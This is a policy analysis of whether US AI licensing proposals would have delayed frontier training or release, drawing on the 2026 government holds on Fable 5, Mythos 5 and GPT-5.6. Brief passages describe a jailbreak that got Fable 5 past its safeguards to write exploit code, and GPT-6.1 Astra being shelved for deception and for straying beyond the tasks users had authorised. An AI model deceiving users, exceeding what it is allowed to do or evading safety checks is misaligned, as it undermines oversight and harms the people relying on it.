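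Under Reading B (a licence for the company), a developer would wait once, while the government set up the oversight body and the body decided on the application. After that, the company could start as many runs as it liked while it kept the licence. The length of the wait depends mostly on whether companies that already develop models may continue in the meantime, and AGORA's copy of the framework has no provision on this. If they may not, every frontier developer in the country would be breaking the law from the day it took effect, because the oversight body would not yet exist to issue licences.

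New American regulators have taken from one to several years to get to this point. President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, on July 21, 2010, and the bureau opened a year later with staff and powers from existing agencies. The Tobacco Control Act, signed on June 22, 2009, gave the FDA the new job of reviewing tobacco products before sale. Broadly, a product on the market by March 22, 2011 could stay there during the review if its maker applied by that date, while anything newer had to wait for a decision. The FDA issued its first decisions on June 25, 2013, four years after the law passed. Checking that an AI company maintains four programs is easier than judging a product, so the shorter wait seems more likely.

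Even a year is very long by the industry's standards. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training run of its next model from November to January. He called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A year is almost nine times as long. Congress would have had strong reasons to let existing developers continue, as it did with existing cigarettes. If it had, the licence would have delayed only newcomers, and most frontier training would have gone ahead on schedule.

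Withdrawing a licence would affect training more than granting one, because it would stop all of a company's covered work. A failed audit could therefore interrupt a run halfway through. But an agency would probably hesitate to withdraw a licence for anything less than a serious failure, and the framework doesn't suggest any grounds for doing so.

Reading C (approval of each model) would delay training only if approval had to come before the run. That does not fit the text well, because the framework's condition is "pre-deployment testing" and there is no model to test before a run. Officials could instead review the developer's plans, its security and the behavior of its previous model, in which case the developer might have to wait before every run. Applying early could shorten the wait, but the developer would then have to settle its plans earlier, and researchers often want to change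 a run until shortly before it starts.

### "Taking steps to initiate a training run"

Two definitions in the 2025 bill fit together poorly. The bill defines an advanced system as one that "was trained" using more than 10^26 operations, so a model does not qualify when its training run begins. But a covered developer includes a person who is "taking steps to initiate a training run" of an advanced system, which, taken literally, means preparing to train a model that has already been trained.

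A court would probably try to give effect to the words about initiating a run by applying them to anyone who sets out to train a model above the threshold. On a stricter reading, the duties would begin only when the run passes 10^26 operations. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations that takes 100 days at a steady speed would reach that point on day 20. The choice of reading hardly matters for an established company. xAI, for example, owns Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts well above the threshold, so it would be a covered developer whatever it was training. Only a newcomer on its first large run could benefit from the stricter reading.

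Section 4 of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 prohibits only deployment. A covered developer may train a model without announcing the run, asking for permission or pausing while officials review its files.

The 2025 bill's two duties continue during the training run, and the Secretary's requests could extend to the partly trained weights, which developers save at intervals. The Secretary could perhaps also make a standing request that every covered developer report each new run, which would be close to the reporting duty in Biden's 2023 order. A company that refused such requests throughout a 100-day run would owe at least $100 million. But it could stop the fine from growing by sending the files while it continued training, and the bill gives the Secretary no power to halt a run, even if the files are alarming.

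Some training might escape even these duties, because the definition of a developer covers systems "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". A company could argue that a model it built only for its own researchers is not for use in commerce. This argument would be weak if the researchers used the model to write code for products on sale, and courts tend to read "commerce" broadly. The sponsors could have ruled it out by mentioning internal use.

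### Indirect pressure on training

A law can slow training without forbidding it, by making it more troublesome or less profitable. There is little evidence on this, and most of it suggests that the 2025 bill would have had a small effect.

Answering requests takes staff time, but a company can keep its chips running while its records are reviewed. The nearest comparison is an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, described in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining the company's performance data, computing records, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace, so the investigation can't have slowed the company much. But the Energy Department could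 demand much more than METR received, which did not include unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

Fear of leaks is a more plausible reason the bill might have delayed a run, though this is still conjecture. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A company that guarded its research data so closely would be reluctant to hand over the weights of a partly trained model. Anthropic has also delayed training over security. Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company put off its next run mainly to improve the protection of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its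 behavior matches what people intend. But it did so voluntarily, and no security incident prompted the decision. A developer that distrusted the department's storage would more likely fight the request, or offer to let officials test the model on its own machines, than postpone training.

Investors might also give less money to companies whose products the government could hold up. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quotes Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. He supports clear regulation but complained that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". He was objecting to unpredictable decisions about access to models, and the article does not indicate that anyone trained less because of them. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record. By then Amodei had publicly asked the industry to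 slow down, and members of Congress were discussing powers to block models. Some buyers may have assumed that Congress would do nothing, but the prospect of regulation evidently did not stop the company from raising money for chips.

The plan due within 360 days would have to recommend licensing requirements, and Coyle is certain that active regulation would follow. Even if he is right, developers might either delay training runs that officials could later interrupt or start them sooner, before they needed permission. Starting sooner seems more likely in an industry where six weeks is considered a long time, but there is no evidence for either.

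Grok-3 provides some evidence about whether companies would keep their runs just under 10^26 operations. Biden's order required companies to report runs above that threshold, yet xAI trained Grok-3 far above it. The model came out the month after Trump revoked the order, so most of the run must have taken place while the requirement was in force. Reporting is a lighter burden than handing over weights, and a company planning a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations would have more reason to trim it than xAI had. But trimming would not delay training, because the run would finish slightly sooner and produce a slightly smaller model.

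### Models that never leave the company

The bill's release ban does not cover internal use, so a company can use a finished model in its own research, including research on the next model.

Companies already do this on a large scale. As of May 2026, Anthropic's Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. In August the company described an unreleased "Model 2". Its staff used Model 2 and another model, Mythos 5, heavily for coding, generating data and agentic work (tasks a model carries out over many steps by itself). Anthropic called Model 2 one of many exploratory versions and had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A ban on releasing Model 2 would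 not have affected how the company used it.

By late November, Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and people inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This account comes from *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources. The 2025 bill would make internal use a little more attractive, because a company could avoid the condition on release by keeping a model to itself. Some people in this debate favor keeping the most capable models inside the companies and offering access through products for science, mathematics and business. The bill would cover such a product if customers could query the model, but apparently would not cover a company that sold only results, such as a new material its model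 had designed.

METR's assessment is the best available measure of how much internal use speeds up later models. METR estimates that AI progress is now twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. On the central estimate, a developer that waited 90 days to release a model could make as much progress in that time as it used to make in 180 days.

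The estimate is uncertain. Lorica notes that it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. At 1.4 times, the 90 days of waiting would still equal 126 days at the old pace.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling implies for the researchers themselves. She works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version. Her argument has three steps:

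1. Models improve through more training compute and through better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve by more than twice as fast to double the total. For example, if methods used to supply half of all progress, they now have to improve three times as fast. If they supplied two-thirds, the figure is 2.5.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, and experiments get no extra compute, the amount of research work has to rise by the square of the speed-up. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for the speed-up, which gives 4 to 9 times as much work.
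3. Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they move faster, so they need still more help to keep up the pace. She puts the present figure at perhaps 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people judge their own productivity badly and the squaring in the second step depends on a very simple model. But if the true speed-up is even about 4 times, taking internal models away from researchers would slow a company far more than keeping them off the market.

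The Energy Department could also easily miss an acceleration in AI progress if it heard about models only when companies were preparing to release them. According to Mowshowitz, adding Anthropic's internal models to the public ones raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. He writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump with Mythos.

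The 2023 framework is slightly stronger here. Its oversight body could audit companies, and companies would have to report adverse incidents whether or not they had released the model involved. Mills points out that unreleased models carried out the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A well-drafted reporting duty would have covered that attack. But reports and audits alone would not have slowed internal research.

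A law aimed at internal use would look quite different from either proposal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks Congress for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people. He also wants the government to block training of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve too. The closest proposal in Congress is the SAFE AI Act draft's limits on capability growth. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve future ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

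Such a wait delays research by less than its full length, because researchers still have the previous model. For example, if the new model made research 20 percent faster than its predecessor does, staff using the old model for 14 days would complete work that would take 14 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 11.7 days with the new one, so the company would lose a little over two days. The loss would be much greater if the new model were a large jump over the last one, which is also when a wait would be most useful.

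### One training run under each rule

Suppose each proposal becomes law on January 1, 2027, and an established developer plans a 100-day run of 5 × 10^26 operations starting on September 1, 2027. The framework's oversight body opens after a year, as the consumer bureau did, and approves every application within 90 days, the review period in the 2024 bill. The developer applies as soon as the body opens. It plans another run for September 1, 2028, but settles the details late, so if that run needs its own approval, it applies only 30 days ahead.

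| Rule | First run starts | First run ends | Added delay | Next run starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new law | September 1, 2027 | December 10, 2027 | None | September 1, 2028 |
| Reading A | September 1, 2027 | December 10, 2027 | None | September 1, 2028 |
| Reading B, existing developers may continue | September 1, 2027 | December 10, 2027 | None | September 1, 2028 |
| Reading B, existing developers must stop | March 31, 2028 | July 9, 2028 | 212 days | September 1, 2028 |
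| Reading C, approval before release | September 1, 2027 | December 10, 2027 | None | September 1, 2028 |
| Reading C, approval before training | March 31, 2028 | July 9, 2028 | 212 days | October 31, 2028 (60 days late) |
| 2025 bill | September 1, 2027 | December 10, 2027 | None | September 1, 2028 |

Under the 2025 bill, the Energy Department would have to establish its program by April 1, 2027, five months before the run started. The plan recommending licensing requirements would be due to Congress on December 27, 17 days after the run ended.

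## How long have governments' reviews before release held models back?

The US government held back frontier models twice in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and most customers had to wait 13 days longer than the first few for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Congress had passed no licensing law, and neither hold followed a published procedure. Officials were worried mainly about the models' ability to break into computers. These two cases are still the best evidence of how long a government delays a model when it has the means to stop it, because earlier American and British reviews were entirely voluntary.

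### Voluntary tests in 2024

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, test major new models before release. The institute and its British counterpart then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on October 22, and o1, which OpenAI released in full on December 5. They tested each model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and gave the developer their findings before release. The public reports came out four weeks after Sonnet's release and 13 days after o1's.

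The institutes said only that their access was limited in time, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the reviews took. Neither developer announced a postponement. The tests had no pass mark, so a bad result could delay a model only if the company decided to wait. When the American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks on Sonnet, they got past its built-in safeguards in most cases, and Anthropic released it anyway. By 2026 officials thought the abilities that safeguards restricted had become far more dangerous, and a much narrower jailbreak led to a model being taken offline.

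CAISI signed similar testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). The agreements allow evaluators to work in classified environments, but they don't make release depend on the results.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, two months after Anthropic had warned that its Mythos model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities to distribute widely. Section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with three parts:

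1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using a classified benchmark of hacking ability.
2. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early.

The 30-day period comes before release to the trusted partners, not to the public. If a developer used all 30 days and then gave its partners a two-week head start, the public would get the model 44 days after the government did.

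An earlier draft of the executive order would have given the government up to 90 days to review models before release. Trump pulled it on May 21, reportedly because he feared it would handicap American companies against Chinese ones (Arnold & Porter, *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight*, 2026). Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

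Taking part is voluntary. The law firm WilmerHale stressed in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that the order gives the government no veto and leaves developers in control of their release dates. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. But this clause limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 preserves federal departments' authority under other laws, and ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those laws to require Anthropic to get a licence.

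### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organizations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity program. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the British institute, private firms and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior.

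At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model inside or outside the United States. The law firm Spencer Fane says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

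Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets Commerce notify a single company that particular exports need a licence. He relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries. Lutnick feared that such services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models, according to a Reuters story published in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

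Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls Lutnick's order the first known case in which the United States applied export controls to a particular frontier model. Commerce had advised companies since 2009 that remote access to cloud software, without a transfer of technology or source code, is not an export. A bill to let the department regulate remote access was pending in Congress, which suggests that some members thought it lacked that power. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out another weakness, that the military intelligence rule concerns a defined set of countries while the order applied to foreign nationals from every country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

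The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried could write the same exploit.

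More than 80 cybersecurity executives sided with the company, signing a letter that called the threat overstated. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and said almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the order, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press story.

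Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, and he named CAISI as the office that does such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). He also confirmed that the departments of State, Defense and Energy had not formally reviewed the letter, because the law did not require it. On the public evidence, Anthropic had a stronger argument than the government about this jailbreak. Officials may also have had classified reasons, though Kessler didn't describe any.

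The hold ended in stages:

- On June 26, 14 days after the order, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" and to its own foreign employees.
- On June 30, after 18 days, Commerce lifted the controls on both models.
- On July 1, after 19 days, Fable 5 returned to the public.

The model with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because it had few users and officials knew who they were. On July 11, 29 days after the order, Mythos was still available only to some trusted US organizations, according to Cyprus Mail (2026).

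During the hold, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases and passes the blocked request to an older model, Opus 4.8. The new classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after this change, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers considered both versions extraordinarily strong. If so, the order is hard to reconcile with CAISI's judgment of the original safeguards.

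Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks proactively, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that co-founder Tom Brown negotiated with Lutnick in person. At the end of June it was still unclear exactly what the company had to do to satisfy the government. The 18 days therefore included testing, repairs and bargaining in unknown proportions, so *t* and *m* in the delay formula can't be separated.

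The formula also fits this case badly because the order came three days after Fable 5's release and interrupted use of the model rather than delaying its launch. Government testers had worked on the safeguards before the launch, but this review did not protect the developer from a hold soon afterward.

In its June 12 statement, Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. It considered the order neither transparent nor fair. It did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but it wanted Congress to create a transparent and fair process for using it.

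### GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 when Commerce acted against Anthropic, and had already been discussing the model with the administration. In late June two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked the company to start with a small group of customers approved by the government. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick spoke to Altman on June 24 and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

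OpenAI complied on June 26. About 20 customers got access, and the company expected the list to grow the following week. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the company shared names with the government, which gave feedback on them.

CAISI tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI released it to everyone on July 9.

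Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and he called the government's technical capabilities "impressive" (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*). He did not list the changes. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to refuse prohibited hacking requests, and classifiers check its answers as it writes them. In riskier cases the system pauses the answer until a larger model has reviewed the conversation, and suspicious activity can lead to a review of the whole account. OpenAI described these protections on June 26, so they were already in place when the preview began, and the later changes may have been adjustments to them.

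OpenAI took part under protest, writing in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and foreign partners. Altman's own objection was narrower. He wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers" (teiss).

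No law obliged OpenAI to wait. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide on timing. On July 17, after the launch, S&P Global reported Kessler's testimony that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary path. OpenAI had not heard that warning when it agreed to the limited preview, but it had good reason not to treat the request as optional, because about two weeks earlier Commerce had in effect forced OpenAI's main rival to switch off its best models. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan complained that officials were deciding who got access company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

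The 13 days between June 26 and July 9 are not necessarily the added delay, because nobody outside OpenAI knows *r*, the day on which it would otherwise have released the model to everyone. There are at least three possibilities:

- If OpenAI would have opened the model to everyone on June 26, the request added 13 days.
- If OpenAI would have started with a small preview anyway, the request added less. The company planned two more weeks of attacks by human testers, and it cited its own uncertainty about the model's abilities as a reason for a phased release.
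- If talks with the government had already pushed the launch back to June 26, the request and the talks together cost more than 13 days.

The first seems closest to the truth, since OpenAI said publicly that it was limiting the preview at the government's request and disliked doing so. Altman's memo to staff, which Axios quoted from The Information, also mentioned a wider release a "couple of weeks later", so the company evidently expected a short wait from the start.

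### The August framework

The agencies finished their voluntary framework by the deadline at the beginning of August. On August 3 the White House said the framework was complete but would not release its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The threshold for which models it covers is classified. Fortune (2026) reported that companies at a White House meeting on August 4 accepted the arrangement, while smaller developers did not know whether it would ever apply to them. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, CBS News reported.

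Another Axios *Scoop* (2026) describes the framework, citing people who had been briefed on it. The framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, and only those that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It leaves developers free to publish weights. The review lasts up to 30 days, involves officials from several agencies, and requires secure storage and detailed logs of who opens the model. The framework would also limit employees' access to the model during the review. If that means the developer's own employees, this would be the first American review to restrict internal use, although only for up to a month and only for companies that agree to it.

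Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testing a nearly final model gives more reliable results, but it moves the day the review starts, *s*, closer to *r*. A 30-day review that starts 10 days before the planned launch delays the launch by 20 days, even if the testers find no problems.

Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that by late September the administration had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. A senior official described this as "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 from the British testers, and the model was available only to some US organizations. Foreign customers could therefore still be waiting for a model that some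 Americans were using, months after Commerce had lifted its June order.

On September 29 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that the first deadlines require the companies to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The companies can do both without delaying a model's release.

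### The big releases of the autumn

If the senior official was right about "every new frontier model", the government reviewed all the leading American models released between September and November. Neither the companies nor the administration appears to have announced a hold on any of them.

OpenAI began a phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra on September 3 (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). The rollout resembles the GPT-5.6 preview, but there is no public evidence that the government asked for the phases. The model had already been paused about a month earlier, after it triggered safety protocols (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*). There is also no sign that the government delayed Google's Gemini 4 or Anthropic's Fable 5.2.

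GPT-6.2 Astra is the best documented of the four. OpenAI released it on November 17 in ChatGPT Work, its coding tool Codex and its API on the same day (Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*), without the separate stage for approved customers that GPT-5.6 had gone through. The private organization SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, published the dates of its own review in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026):

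| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 26 | SecureBio gets access |
| October 30 | It delivers preliminary findings |
| November 6 | OpenAI supplies updated versions |
| November 13 | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| November 17 | OpenAI releases the model |

The testers found that an early version of the model, with its outer layer of biological classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening of dangerous biological orders. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request in the test. The process, including this fix, took 22 days and may have added no delay, since testing overlapped with the company's own preparations. SecureBio is not a government body and had no power over the launch, but its timetable shows that a useful review can fit into about three weeks.

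One explanation for the lack of announced delays in the autumn is that government reviews also ran in parallel and finished before the companies were ready to release. Another is that officials did delay some models and the companies didn't announce it. This is hard to rule out because the framework is unpublished and includes nondisclosure requirements.

### Delays that companies chose

OpenAI made a much bigger change to its schedule on its own initiative. In late September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The model was reportedly more deceptive and had trouble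 staying within the tasks users had authorized.

This was not a government review, but it is a useful comparison. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October. Its customers got the next model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, which was 17 to 47 days later, depending on the planned day. Anthropic, out of caution, held Mythos back for longer. It gave the model to a limited group in April and did not offer the public a version until Fable 5 in June. Companies' own safety decisions in 2026 thus delayed models about as long as the government did, or longer.

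If a government review had uncovered GPT-6.1's deceptiveness first, the same wait would probably have looked like a regulatory delay.

### Who the testers answer to

CAISI has no power to stop a model by itself, but its findings matter to those who do. The center, since renamed CAISSI, is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department. On November 8, 2026, the Associated Press reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)).

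The concern is understandable after the summer's events. The administration had a separate dispute with Anthropic. The company's contract talks with the Pentagon had failed over limits on military use of its models, and the Defense Department had declared it a supply-chain risk in March. No public evidence shows that this dispute influenced the June order or how long it lasted. But a company that suspects political motives needs some way to check the technical findings against it, and Lutnick's letter contained no specifics about the security concern. Making the British institute wait for American tests weakens one outside check on the same models.

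Political control could shorten a review as easily as lengthen it. A White House that wanted to help a favored developer, or to get an American model out before a Chinese one, could press its testers to finish early.

### China's filing rules

China has had a compulsory review for longer. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on August 15, 2023. A company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, filing works more like approval of each model than registration, because the regulator examines the service and companies wait for it to accept the filing before they launch. The measures exempt organizations that don't serve the public in mainland China, so training and internal use don't require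 review.

The search company Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot on March 16, 2023, at first only for invited users and people on a waiting list. It opened the service to everyone on August 31, along with several other Chinese developers that had received approval. That was 168 days after the unveiling but only 16 days after the rules took effect. The regulator had published a draft in April, but the final rules did not exist for most of the 168 days, and Baidu was still improving the product. The review therefore delayed the public release by at most 168 days, and Baidu might well have used part of that time for testing anyway.

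Later Chinese waits are harder to measure because the regulator's public lists show when a service completed its filing but not when the company applied. The regulator had accepted filings for 302 services by the end of 2024, which shows that a government can run compulsory reviews on that scale. But much of the assessment concerns whether a model's answers are politically acceptable, so the reviews are a poor guide to how long American officials would need to examine one frontier model for risks of hacking or loss of control.

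### The delays compared

| Model and users | What held it back | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet; o1 | Voluntary tests by the US and UK institutes | 2024 | 2024 | No delay announced |
| Mythos 5, approved US organizations | Export-control order | June 12, 2026 | June 26, 2026 | 14 days |
| Fable 5, everyone | Export-control order | June 12, 2026 | July 1, 2026 | 19 days |
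| Mythos 5, other organizations | Export-control order, then continued limits on access | June 12, 2026 | After July 11, 2026 | More than 29 days |
| GPT-5.6, everyone | White House request | June 26, 2026 | July 9, 2026 | 13 days, if OpenAI would otherwise have released it to everyone on June 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4, Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | Presumably reviewed under the August framework | Autumn 2026 | Autumn 2026 | No government hold announced |
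| Ernie Bot, everyone | China's rules, and the wait for them | March 16, 2023 | August 31, 2023 | At most 168 days |

The two American holds of known length occurred in the same month, under an administration that was improvising. Both concerned closed models from companies eager to cooperate, and both had the personal attention of a cabinet secretary. A routine review of a less prominent developer might take longer, or it might go faster because officials and companies would already have a procedure to follow.

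Officials in both cases examined hacking ability, which is comparatively easy to test because a model either finds a working exploit or doesn't. Reviews for scheming or loss of control might not be as quick, since tests for those are much less settled. Because most of the public account comes from the companies, the dates are better documented than the government's findings.

Nobody has reported that either hold delayed a training run. The government came closest to interfering with research when it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using Mythos 5 for 14 days. The company's staff rely on its best models for their work, so the ban may have slowed some of them down, but Anthropic has not published an estimate of the time it lost.

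## Would either proposal have delayed public release?

Under either proposal, the delay to a release could have ranged from none to more than a year. Its length depends on how officials interpret a few undefined terms, when their review starts, and how much time a developer leaves between having a testable model and releasing it. That gap has shrunk a great deal since the 2023 framework came out.

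### The gap before release

GPT-4, the framework's own example, had a long gap. The system card in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) (a system card is a developer's account of a model's risks and tests) dates the end of training to August 2022. "We spent 6 months making GPT-4 safer and more aligned," OpenAI (2023) wrote when it released the model on March 14, 2023. Counting from the last day of August, *r* is 195 days. If a 30-day review had started two months into that period and found nothing to fix:

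max(0, 60 + 30 + 0 − 195) = 0 days

Officials could have started their review as late as February 12, 2023 without delaying the launch. Even a 90-day review, the limit in the 2024 bill, would have finished in time if it had begun by December 14, 2022.

Testers had far less time with later models. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some safety testers less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. Sources told the paper that the company wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI (The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). Developers' own documents broadly support this account. The blogger miclchen collected the published dates in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, with an AI model's help, and spot-checked them. METR had six days with o1-preview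 in 2024 and seven with GPT-4.5 in 2025. The British institute had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

Day 0 in the table is the day an outside tester first got the model, which is a rough guide to when a government review could have started. The exception is GPT-4, where day 0 is August 31, 2022. The table assumes the review starts on day 0 and leads to no fixes.

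| Model | Days until release (*r*) | Delay from a 13-day review | Delay from a 30-day review | Delay from a 90-day review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 195 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 28 | 0 | 2 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 12 | 1 | 18 | 78 |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 21 | 0 | 9 | 69 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) | 22 | 0 | 8 | 68 |

If the review had started on the planned release day instead, every model in the table would have been delayed by the full 13, 30 or 90 days. Time spent on fixes would lengthen the delay in either case. OpenAI took a week to supply a better version of GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio's first findings. If GPT-5.5 had also needed a week of fixes, a 30-day review starting on day 0 would have delayed it by 16 days instead of nine.

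The gap fell sharply after GPT-4 but hasn't kept falling. Since 2025 it has mostly been two to four weeks for models with published dates, which may not be typical. These figures probably overstate the delay a review would have to cause, because a developer that knew the law required a review could hand over a version earlier. But an early version may behave differently from the released one. Anthropic gave Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, a second version of Opus 4.6 two days after the first. If the law accepted only the final version, *s* would move closer to the release date.

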